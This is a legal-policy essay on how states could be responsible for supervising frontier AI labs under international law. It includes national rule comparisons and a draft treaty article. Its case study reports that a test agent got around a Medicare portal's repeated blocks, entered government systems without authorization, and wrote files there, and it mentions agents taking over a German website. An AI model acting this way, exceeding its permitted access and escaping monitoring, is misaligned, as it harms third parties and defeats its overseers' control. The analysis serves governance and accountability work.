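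Risk assessment has the firmest legal basis of these measures, because failing to do one can be a breach even if no harm follows. Before testing an AI agent's hacking ability, a lab would have to work out which networks the agent could reach if its isolation failed, and which countries those networks are in. The lab can write the assessment itself, but a regulator that filed it without reading it would struggle to show vigilance.

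### Once a model is running

Pulp Mills also requires monitoring after a project starts, and the Trail Smelter award shows how detailed that monitoring can be. A rule for AI modelled on the smelter's limits would make a lab log every connection its agents make outside the test network and halt a run automatically if an agent contacts an address not on an approved list. Inspectors could read the logs. The rule should also cover models that a company uses only internally. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems this way for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight.

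Incident reporting follows from the Prevention Articles and the UN cyber norm, because officials cannot pass on what the company has not told them. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on the 21st that it was responsible. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, it would have spent those days investigating an unknown intruder while a company in another country had logs that identified the source. A useful rule would set a reporting deadline in hours and cover intrusions that have not yet hurt anybody. Each report would also give the government the knowledge on which the cyber duty depends.

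The duty to warn the affected state goes back to Corfu Channel. For an AI intrusion, the warning could be short. A victim needs the times of the intrusion, the network addresses and accounts the agent used, and the names of the files it touched. None of this reveals how the model works. To make such warnings possible, the lab must keep records good enough to identify everyone its agent has affected.

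Enforcement means officials can stop an agent, suspend a deployment and punish a company that hides an incident. The Chamber's rule that victims must be able to claim compensation in the sponsoring state's courts comes from the law of the sea, so a court might not extend it to AI.

### Cloud providers as supervisors

A government could do part of this work through the companies that rent out computing power, as Luo proposes in *From Compute to Coercion* (2026). The paper is mainly about foreign influence campaigns, hacking and surveillance that each fall short of an unlawful intervention but together put pressure on a state. National liability rules usually apply only after such harm, and a victim can often use international law only if the operation is grave enough and the victim can attribute it to a state. The state owes the duty, where one exists, and meets it partly by regulating cloud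 companies. Luo does not argue that the companies themselves owe duties under international law.

Under the proposal, providers would identify their customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity, and suspend or restrict access in particular cases. How much the state demands of a provider would depend on the following:

- how severe and likely the harm is
- what the provider knows about the risk
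- how much control it has over the infrastructure
- what means it reasonably has available
- how much leverage it has over the customer or the workload

Most of these factors also appear in the climate opinion and in the Bosnian Genocide judgment's test of capacity to influence.

A provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and often where the customer's traffic goes, so a very large training run is hard to hide from it. If a foreign criminal group rents servers to run a released model, the provider may be the only company able to cut the group off. Luo's proposal therefore helps with customers abroad, for whom the host state's duty is otherwise weakest.

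A cloud provider usually cannot see what a customer's program is doing. Encryption and privacy terms prevent it from looking, and forcing it to look would revive the surveillance objection that governments raise against monitoring networks. Chip counts also do not show what a model has learned to do, or whether an agent has permission to enter the system it is connecting to. A customer can split its work among several providers. Google, Meta and some other developers own large data centres, so the provider would be the same company the regulator is supervising. Nobody's records cover a copy of a released model running on a criminal's own machines. Cloud rules are a good way to find large undeclared projects, but the regulator would still have to enter the lab to learn whether a particular test is safe.

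### National rules in December 2026

The main American law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's equivalent starts on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Most of a similar Illinois act starts the same day, according to Wilson Sonsini, which calls it the first state AI law to require independent audits. The Illinois act will also bar covered companies from developing or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (DLA Piper, 2026). This will be the closest any American law has come to prior authorization, though it requires a filing and a fee, not approval of the model.

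At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order offers developers a voluntary way to give officials early access, for up to 30 days, to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorize mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

The table covers binding rules in force in December 2026, with voluntary arrangements marked as such.

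| Element of due care | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law on developers | California's SB 53; no federal statute on frontier AI | AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2023 measures on generative AI services for the public | No statute on frontier AI |
| Authorization or notice | No prior approval; transparency report for each new model | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold | Security assessment and filing before some public services launch | Voluntary access for government testers |
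| Risk assessment | Published framework; confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months | Required, for risks at EU level | Security assessment, largely about content | Voluntary |
| Monitoring by the state | Review of company reports; no routine inspection | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Regulators can inspect services | Tests by the AI Security Institute, by agreement |
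| Incident reporting | To California within 15 days, sooner if lives are at risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Cybersecurity incidents, some within hours | No AI-specific duty |
| Warning affected foreign states | None | None outside the EU | None | None |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Orders to correct or suspend a service; fines | General law only |

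None of the four requires anyone to warn a foreign government that a lab's agent has entered its systems. Under SB 53, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the list does not include foreign ministries. If California ignored a report, the United States would be responsible, because international law treats local authorities as organs of the state. It could not defend itself by arguing that the federal government had never seen the report.

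Developers would not have to report many incidents to California. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a lab whose agent copied a foreign ministry's files would often not have to report it. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

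The EU's rules are the most complete, but they are designed to protect the EU. Developers must assess systemic risks "at Union level", so damage confined to Brazil or Australia may not count. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which might have left OpenAI's July evaluation outside it. China's 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, and they focus more on what a chatbot tells Chinese users than on what an agent does to foreign networks. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many of the strongest models before release, which is real supervision, but a lab can refuse. Britain hosts fewer frontier developers than the United States, so due diligence might require it to legislate less.

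The American position could change. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Measured against the list above, they differ a good deal:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is weak on the first element. Independent organizations would do the evaluating.
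- The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the clearest form of authorization. It also relies on independent evaluators.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to due care, although most of it would not take effect for 18 months. By this account, none of them would require a warning to a foreign government.

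Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If officials do review models informally before release, a court applying customary international law could give the United States some credit, because due diligence depends on what a government did as well as on its statutes. But the Chamber distrusted arrangements that other states could not see or enforce, and they can neither see nor enforce an informal review.

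### Gaps in developer liability

If a host state has taken due care, a victim abroad can sue only the company. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that liability law has essential gaps for AI agents, especially for model developers. A developer may have built the model without choosing the task, the tools or the target.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) thinks the statute assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants lawmakers to require technical means of tracing an agent's actions before courts have to improvise. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that rejecting this defence does not settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. A victim could therefore defeat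 the autonomy defence and still lose by suing the wrong company.

These gaps matter more because the White House has preferred lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubt that American law covers agents that go beyond their instructions. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the disagreement. Europe has a similar problem. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), wants new legislation to replace it.

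Some lawyers think ordinary rules are adequate. An article in Lawfare accepts that developers are often best placed to detect and fix defects, but would also hold users responsible when they knowingly rely on an unreliable tool. Holding users responsible makes sense for a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate, but it does not help a foreign ministry that never used the agent. Kierans and colleagues see more promise in negligence, because American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was customary. In 1932 a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver on board, even though most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, voluntary standards such as those in the White House accord could become evidence against a lab that ignored them.

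A liability gap weakens the host state's position, because a government that relies on lawsuits to keep its labs careful would have to show that the lawsuits could succeed. The gap does not by itself put the state in breach, unless a court adopts the Chamber's rule on access to compensation.

### Expertise, secrecy, certainty and competition

Critics of strict supervision doubt that officials understand frontier models well enough to supervise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a federal proposal that relies on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, notes that a check before release is only as strong as the agency that performs it. It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs at present, so the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry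 of private assessors. A rich country can manage five companies, and due diligence takes a state's means into account, so the United States could not excuse weak supervision by citing a shortage of experts it had chosen not to hire. Private auditors can fill some of the shortfall. In September California passed laws setting criteria for independent verifiers and creating a register of AI auditors, though the register need not exist until 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient, so the state would still need some experts of its own.

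Secrecy is a harder problem, since a file on how to disable a model's safeguards would be worth stealing. Governments can limit this danger. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and keeps summaries of internal risks confidential, and the June executive order makes early access subject to confidentiality and cybersecurity conditions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Inspectors can also work on the lab's own machines, so that the weights never leave the building. But with all this confidentiality, foreign governments cannot check whether supervision is adequate. Publishing the rules, the number of inspections and the penalties would help them without exposing a model.

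A standard of care that rises with capability binds the state, which can give companies the certainty they might fairly ask for by turning the standard into fixed rules and revising them from time to time. The American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Such thresholds are easy to apply but can miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, so the EU lets the Commission designate models on other grounds. OpenAI has itself called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, which suggests that at least one leading lab could accept a moving standard.

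Strict states may lose their labs to more permissive ones. The Metals Company's turn to the United States shows that companies do look for governments that will approve their plans. The evidence from AI so far suggests otherwise. OpenAI backed the California auditing laws, and according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it has endorsed the three state laws as the basis of a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a developer's voluntary framework written to match them. But these rules are light, and a company that welcomes disclosure might still leave to avoid licensing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even the auditing laws, arguing that they would add to regulatory fragmentation.

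New York's act will cover models that operate even partly in the state, and the EU regulates any developer that sells there, so a lab that moved abroad would still have to comply to keep those customers. But it could move its research on unreleased models out of reach, including tests like the one that went wrong in July. The new host state would then owe the same duty under customary law, though a poorer government could argue that it was able to do less.

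## The 2026 OpenAI breach of an Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI is an American company, so the United States is the host state. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, the researcher Cory Alpert called it perhaps the first time a frontier model had hacked a government's servers of its own volition. The agent did little damage, and Australia has complained only to the company, but the case is real and most of its dates are public.

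### From the test to the apology

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the Medicare portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

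OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. It started reviewing old test runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and recorded the Australian intrusion on 11 August. Early in September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California to discuss working together. OpenAI told Australia about the breach on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for public reports of security flaws. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the intrusion to its discovery and another 30 to the email. Stone adds that OpenAI had about 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm already in touch with ministers' offices.

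Australian officials were slow too. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, according to documents the government tabled in parliament in November (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He had spoken to Altman that day and complained about the delay and the mailbox. He set up a taskforce under his department, asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and referred the incident to parliament's committee on AI.

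OpenAI apologized on 29 September. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had waited since mid-August because it wanted to give the government a full account. Its agents had also entered the sites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. The company had since cut such tests off from the live internet, and it said its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. It also promised its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

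Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon promised immediate notice of any further breach and a review of tests going back to November 2025 (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, and had warned more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

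The government published the taskforce's findings on 10 November and accepted all 18 recommendations. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI's disclosure had been inadequate in timing and method. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. According to EconoTimes, it also called for agencies to examine a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit by neglecting reasonable precautions against harm from its models. Neither proposal is law, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The parliamentary committee was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

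### Other AI intrusions in 2026

Several similar incidents became public between July and September, and the dates matter for what the American government could have known:

- Hugging Face: the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible.
- A German website: OpenAI agents took it over in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. EJIL: Talk! links to a Reuters report of 4 September.
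- Three companies that Anthropic has not named: Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into their systems.
- A fourth Anthropic incident, involving an early version of Claude: the company reported it on 9 September.

OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to enter the US Department of Education's website over the summer.

### The breach under each rule

The agent's conduct is not an act of the United States. Nobody has suggested that American officials ordered the intrusion, and OpenAI was running its own research, so no government had the effective control of the operation that attribution requires. Alpert notes that the White House has promoted American AI to allies as "trusted technology", but promoting an industry does not amount to directing a particular test or adopting its results.

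A rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would change that result, at least in part. The United States had no federal system for authorizing or supervising the test, so it would have breached the duty to do so even if the agent had stayed on task. On the traditional reading of Article VI, it would also be responsible for the intrusion itself, but only if the intrusion broke a rule that binds states, most likely the duty to respect Australia's sovereignty. The case for a violation is weak for copying statistics from a portal that kept working and somewhat stronger for writing files to a government server.

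If a rule like the Liability Convention applied to AI, the United States would be liable even without fault, because the portal is on the ground, where the Convention imposes strict liability. Australia would still have to show injury or property damage, and the agent caused neither unless leaving a file on a server counts as damage. Australia could claim the cost of its investigation, as Canada did after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed there, but the Soviet Union settled that claim without conceding that such costs were recoverable.

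The duty to prevent and the cyber duty are the rules that might bind the United States today. The duty to prevent covers only significant harm and, on the narrower view, only harm with physical causes. Australian ministers have described the harm as slight. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The next day Albanese said there was no evidence of any harm, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Both men were reassuring the public about its medical records, but American lawyers would quote them. Their statements would also weaken a claim under the cyber duty, which requires serious adverse consequences and depends on what the host state knew.

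### What Washington knew

No public evidence suggests that any American official knew about the test on 18 June. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so the government could not have learned it from the company. Australia would therefore have to argue that American officials should have known of the danger beforehand.

Some evidence supports that. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, on 7 April. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, published advice on such models two days later and again on 30 April. The US government almost certainly knew at least as much about American products as the Australian government did, and its June executive order on early access was aimed at models with these skills. According to Stone, the New York Times also reported that OpenAI employees had complained about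 poor monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face incident and that the company ignored them.

But officials who know that a model can hack on request do not necessarily expect it to hack while looking up spending on skin medicines. The German incident was closer to the Australian one, but it did not become public until September. The employees' complaints show what the company knew, and a company's knowledge does not count as the state's. A regulator might have learned of the complaints by questioning OpenAI's safety staff, but a state is at fault for not asking only if it had a duty to seek out such information. The International Court of Justice has recognized that duty for environmental risks, and a court would have to extend it to software.

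The confidential risk summaries that large developers must send to California could change this assessment, because notice to a state government is notice to the United States. If a summary sent before June showed that agents were running on the live internet with little monitoring, American officials had notice of a specific risk. Australia cannot read the summaries, so it would have to ask for them or ask a court to infer what they contain.

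After 21 July the United States could no longer plead ignorance, because it knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked outsiders. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice by 24 July, so one government took no more than three days to respond. From then on a careful host state would have told OpenAI to isolate its tests, search its past runs and warn anyone its agents had affected. OpenAI says it did these things on its own initiative. The strength of a US defence would depend on whether officials checked that OpenAI had done them properly or never asked.

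After the change in July, officials had specific reason to expect an intrusion, so a claim under the cyber duty would be plausible for any later intrusion that was also serious. The June breach was already over, so the July news could matter only to the duty to warn. OpenAI knew about the breach for 30 days before it emailed Services Australia. If American officials also knew during that time and said nothing, their silence would be their own omission, much like Albania's in the Corfu Channel. There is no public evidence that they knew.

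| Rule | Intrusion of 18 June | Similar intrusion after July |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Not an act of the United States | The same |
| A rule like Article VI, if one applied to AI | Breach of the duty to authorize and supervise; on the traditional reading, responsibility for the intrusion too if it violated sovereignty | The same |
| Liability without breach, if a rule applied to AI | Compensation owed, but little provable damage | Depends on the damage |
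| Duty to prevent | Probably no breach, since the harm was slight and not physical | Easier to foresee, but still no breach unless the harm is significant |
| Cyber duty | No breach, for lack of knowledge and serious consequences | Possible breach if the harm is serious and officials did nothing about a known risk |

### Proving that the failure caused the damage

Even if Australia brought a claim and persuaded a court that the United States had neglected a duty to supervise OpenAI, it would still have to show that this neglect caused its loss to get compensation. Friškovec reports that several contributors to the symposium on state responsibility regard the role of causation in this field as vague. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link.

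OpenAI's own account makes part of Australia's case easy to prove. The company says that its new monitoring would have caught the agent and that its tests now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. An inexpensive precaution would therefore probably have prevented the breach. But Australia would also have to show that a reasonable American regulator would have required that precaution before 18 June. A rule requiring labs to notify officials of tests run without the usual safeguards would have covered this test, but an official who read the notice would have seen a research exercise on health spending and might well have let it proceed.

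The delay in telling Australia is easier to blame on the absence of American regulation. If federal law had required developers to report such incidents within three days, Australia would have known by the middle of August. But the delay seems to have done Australia almost no harm, because the agent had gone, OpenAI found no sign that it had kept any access, and nobody else is known to have used the same flaw. Australia could win a declaration about the delay but little compensation.

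Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's logs. Australia's own server records show what the agent did on those servers, but not what the company's staff saw or told American officials. Australia would ask a court to infer the rest, as in the Corfu Channel case, and would have a good argument if the United States refused to order the company to hand over the logs.

### Stopping, promising and paying

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles, a state must end a wrongful act that is continuing and, if the circumstances call for it, offer assurances that it will not repeat the act. The intrusion ended in June, but the failure to supervise might be continuing. Australia would therefore ask the United States to start supervising and to tell other governments promptly when an American AI agent enters their systems.

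The United States has given such an assurance before. In 1999, Arizona executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, after officials had failed to tell them of their right to contact their consulate. Germany sued, and in 2001 the International Court of Justice held that an apology was not enough in such a case. The court found that an American programme for informing arrested foreigners of their rights met Germany's request for a general assurance. In the Australian case, all the promises have come from OpenAI. They are fairly detailed, but they do not bind the United States, and OpenAI's future managers could drop them.

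Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money. Stone asked what the response had cost in staff time and outside help, and nobody could tell him. Much of that cost may not be recoverable. In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 for damage that Nicaragua had done to a wetland. In the same judgment it said that a state generally cannot claim its officials' regular salaries, but can claim overtime and the wages of extra staff it had to hire. If Australia had spent A$2 million on the incident and A$1.7 million of that was the ordinary pay of its cyber security officials, it could expect to recover A$300,000 at most. The Trail Smelter arbitrators refused such costs altogether.

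A court could reduce even that sum. Under the 2001 Articles, reparation takes account of the injured state's own negligence. The portal had a flaw that an agent found while researching something else, and the government has since ordered departments to urgently review outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Australia could fairly reply that a website owner's carelessness does not entitle a stranger to break in.

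Since the money involved is so small, the most useful remedy would be satisfaction, which under the Articles can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. OpenAI has apologized at least twice. The United States has not, and it owes no apology if it broke no rule.

### Which court could hear the claim

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in October 1985, after the Court had ruled that it could hear Nicaragua's case. Other states can still sue the United States under a treaty that refers disputes to the Court, as Germany did in the LaGrand case, but in 2005 the United States left the protocol that Germany had used. No such treaty covers the supervision of AI labs. Australia and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention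 on Cybercrime, which requires states to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate it. Disputes under the convention go to arbitration or to the Court only if both sides agree.

Suing in national courts would be no easier. In Australia, the Foreign States Immunities Act of 1985 protects foreign governments from most lawsuits. It makes an exception for injury and for damage to tangible property, but only when the act or omission that caused the harm happened in Australia. American regulators' inaction happened in the United States, and copied statistics are not tangible property. In American courts, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes injuries that arise abroad and decisions that involve policy discretion. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the policy exclusion to the way the Federal Aviation Administration inspected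 aircraft designs, and a decision not to regulate AI tests is even more clearly a policy decision.

Australia could get an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice without American consent. The General Assembly can request one, as it did on climate change, if a majority of the states voting agree. The opinion would not bind the United States. The Assembly would do better to ask about the duties of host states generally than about one statistics portal.

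Australia could much more easily act against the company, by prosecuting or suing OpenAI in Australian courts. *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* (Combs, 2026) reported that Albanese expected consequences of some kind. In *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore discusses how existing criminal and privacy law may apply to such intrusions. Criminal law generally requires intent, and neither OpenAI nor its staff seems to have intended the breach, which may be why the review raised the idea of a failure-to-prevent offence.

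### Countermeasures

Where no court has jurisdiction, an injured state may take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally breach an obligation to the other state but are allowed as a way to make it comply with the law. Australia might, for example, suspend a concession to American companies under the two countries' trade agreement. It would first have to call on the United States to comply, give notice of the planned measures and offer to negotiate. The measures would have to be proportionate to the injury, and Australia would have to lift them once the United States complied.

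Proportionality alone would leave Australia very little it could lawfully do over a few files of medical statistics. A state also takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if the United States turned out to have no duty, Australia would be the only state in breach of international law. The United States does not accept that due diligence binds it in cyberspace, and Australia's own 2020 statement says only that states "should" act.

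Australia could take unfriendly but lawful steps without proving that anyone had breached an international obligation. It could refuse to buy OpenAI's products or require them to meet new safety rules, as long as it kept to its trade commitments. The government has largely done the opposite. Its review recommends encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, reasoning that their presence would give the government more leverage over them.

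### Whom Australia addressed

At his press conference, Albanese directed his complaints at OpenAI and Altman. Parliament questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the taskforce asked whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Australia appears to have made no public claim against the United States, though it may have protested privately. The United States appears to have made no public statement about its own responsibility. Alpert expected the alliance and OpenAI's importance to American power to shape Australia's response.

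Sceptics could treat Australia's silence as evidence that the United States had no legal duty to stop its labs from doing this, since one would expect Australia to say so if it believed there was such a duty. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, a failure to react over time can show that states accept a practice as lawful, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

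Australia could have reacted at any time since September, but it is less clear that it needed to. The United States had not claimed a right to leave its labs unsupervised, so Australia had no such claim to contradict. A few months is also a short time, and a government may drop a good claim because the harm was small, the company is cooperating or the other state is an ally. International judges have been wary of inferring law from this kind of restraint. In the Lotus case of 1927, France argued that states had no right to prosecute foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas because they had rarely done so. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that such restraint proves a rule only if states held back because they felt legally obliged to.

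The argument from silence would be stronger if many governments behaved the same way for years. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organizations about incidents, and some of them may belong to governments that accept a binding cyber duty. Silence from one of those governments would be stronger evidence than silence from Australia, which has never said the duty binds anyone. Australia's statements since the breach concern future rules. On 21 September, three days before it disclosed the breach, it joined more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI models. Sceptics can argue that states do not campaign for rules they already have, but governments quite often ask for a treaty to spell out a duty they think exists.

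Australia could also lose its own claim by staying silent, because a state that acquiesces in a breach may lose the right to complain of it. Losing a claim this way usually takes a long time. Nauru sued Australia in 1989 over phosphate mining that had ended by 1968, and in 1992 the International Court of Justice rejected Australia's objection that the claim was too late. Australia can protect its position early and with little effort by sending the United States a note that reserves its rights. The note would also add to state practice on AI, of which there is almost none.

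## What a treaty modelled on space law would need

Australia would have had a simpler case against the United States if a treaty had treated OpenAI's agent as the Outer Space Treaty treats a private satellite. Article VI of that treaty identifies the state that must answer for a company and requires that state to authorize and supervise the company's activities. States could write a similar article for frontier AI, but they would have to account for the differences between AI models and rockets that matter for regulation, and settle several questions that Article VI leaves open.

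### Rockets and models

A rocket launch has more in common with training or releasing an AI model than with using one. Regulators can examine each launch separately, even though a rocket lifted off about every 28 hours in 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog, or roughly 310 times that year. They could never examine each use of an AI model, but only about five companies train models at the frontier.

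| Private launches | Frontier AI | Consequence for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred a year | Few frontier training runs, but countless tests and millions of users | Authorize training, dangerous tests and releases, not each use |
| Other governments can detect a launch | A training run looks like other data-centre work | Add reporting and inspection |
| The rocket leaves from one place | The company, the computers and the users may be in different countries | Give each state a defined role |
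| Licensing systems already exist | Most host states do not license labs | Allow time to pass laws |
| An operator controls its satellite, and nobody can copy it | Anyone can copy and alter released weights | Supervision of the developer stops working after release |

Copying is the only difference in the table that makes Article VI unworkable as a template, and only for AI models whose weights the developer has released or had stolen. The other differences affect how a treaty would be drafted. Even secrecy is manageable for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments can find large training projects because these need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which officials could trace through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistle-blowers.

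That advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued long enough, people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, and no government could license everyone who owns one.

### An article for AI

An AI version of Article VI could read:

1. Each Party is responsible for the covered activities of any developer, public or private, that has its main management in the Party's territory, whether or not the Party took due care.
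2. Covered activities are training a model above the threshold in the annex, testing it, using it inside the company, running it for customers and releasing it.
3. No covered activity may involve entering another Party's government or critical computer systems without permission, or cause death, injury or serious damage in another Party's territory.
4. The responsible Party must authorize training, hazardous tests and releases in advance, and must supervise the model for as long as the developer controls it. Other Parties must not host a covered activity that lacks this authorization. If the developer's home state is not a Party, the Party that hosts the computers takes its place.
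5. For what customers choose to do with a model, and for copies outside the developer's control, a Party is responsible only if it failed to take due care over the developer.
6. A Party that learns that a covered activity has affected another Party must tell it within three days.
7. Developers must carry insurance, and the Parties must maintain a fund for victims whom insurance does not cover.
8. If several Parties run a developer together, each of them is responsible for it.

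Paragraph 8 adapts Article VI's rule on international organizations and would apply to a laboratory that several governments set up jointly. Paragraph 3 has no counterpart in Article VI, which relies on the rest of the Outer Space Treaty for the rules that companies can break, such as the ban on testing weapons on the Moon. An AI treaty that made states responsible for companies but set no such rules would leave a victim arguing about whether an intrusion violates sovereignty.

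### Which activities count

Governments have so far preferred to regulate the later stages of a model's life. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that officials who negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention resisted detailed rules on research and wanted to concentrate on use and deployment, where they thought the risks to people's rights arose. The intrusions during OpenAI's own tests in 2026 are evidence against that view, because a treaty that applied only from release would not have covered them.

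The treaty needs a different rule for acts that customers choose. The United States answers for SpaceX's satellites, but nobody thinks it answers for an email that a customer sends over them. Paragraph 5 therefore provides that if a customer tells an agent to attack a hospital, the developer's state is responsible only if it neglected its duty to supervise. If the customer asked for a market report and the agent broke into a statistics office to get the figures, paragraph 1 should apply, because the customer did not choose the intrusion. A tribunal would have to decide cases in between, such as one where a customer gives an agent stolen passwords and a vague task.

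### Which state is the appropriate one

Suppose a company headquartered in Canada trains a model in a Norwegian data centre. While doing a routine task for a customer in Brazil, the company's agent breaks into the Kenyan tax office. Kenya could not tell from Article VI's phrase "the appropriate State Party" which government to address. In his commentary for McGill University, Wedenig notes that engineers in several countries may work on the same software, which could increase the number of responsible states.

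Canada is the best choice for the responsible state because its officials can question the managers who decide what the company builds and how it tests. Norway can measure the data centre's electricity use and shut the centre down, but may know nothing about the model. Brazil has authority over a customer who did nothing wrong. The draft makes Canada responsible and gives Norway the narrower duty not to host unauthorized work.

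The draft uses a company's place of main management rather than its place of registration because a company can change its registration cheaply. Countries with light rules could otherwise attract labs, as sponsors of convenience might attract mining companies. A company could still split its management between two countries. The simplest solution is to hold both states responsible for all of the damage and let them divide the cost, as launching states do.

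### What triggers authorization

States have never agreed on the altitude at which outer space begins. Von der Dunk sees some consensus building around 100 kilometres, but the United States has argued against any fixed altitude because new technology might make it confusing. The lack of a boundary has caused little trouble in space law, since nobody disputes that a satellite in orbit is in space. An AI treaty would need to define which development it covers from the start, because a developer has to know before it begins whether it needs permission.

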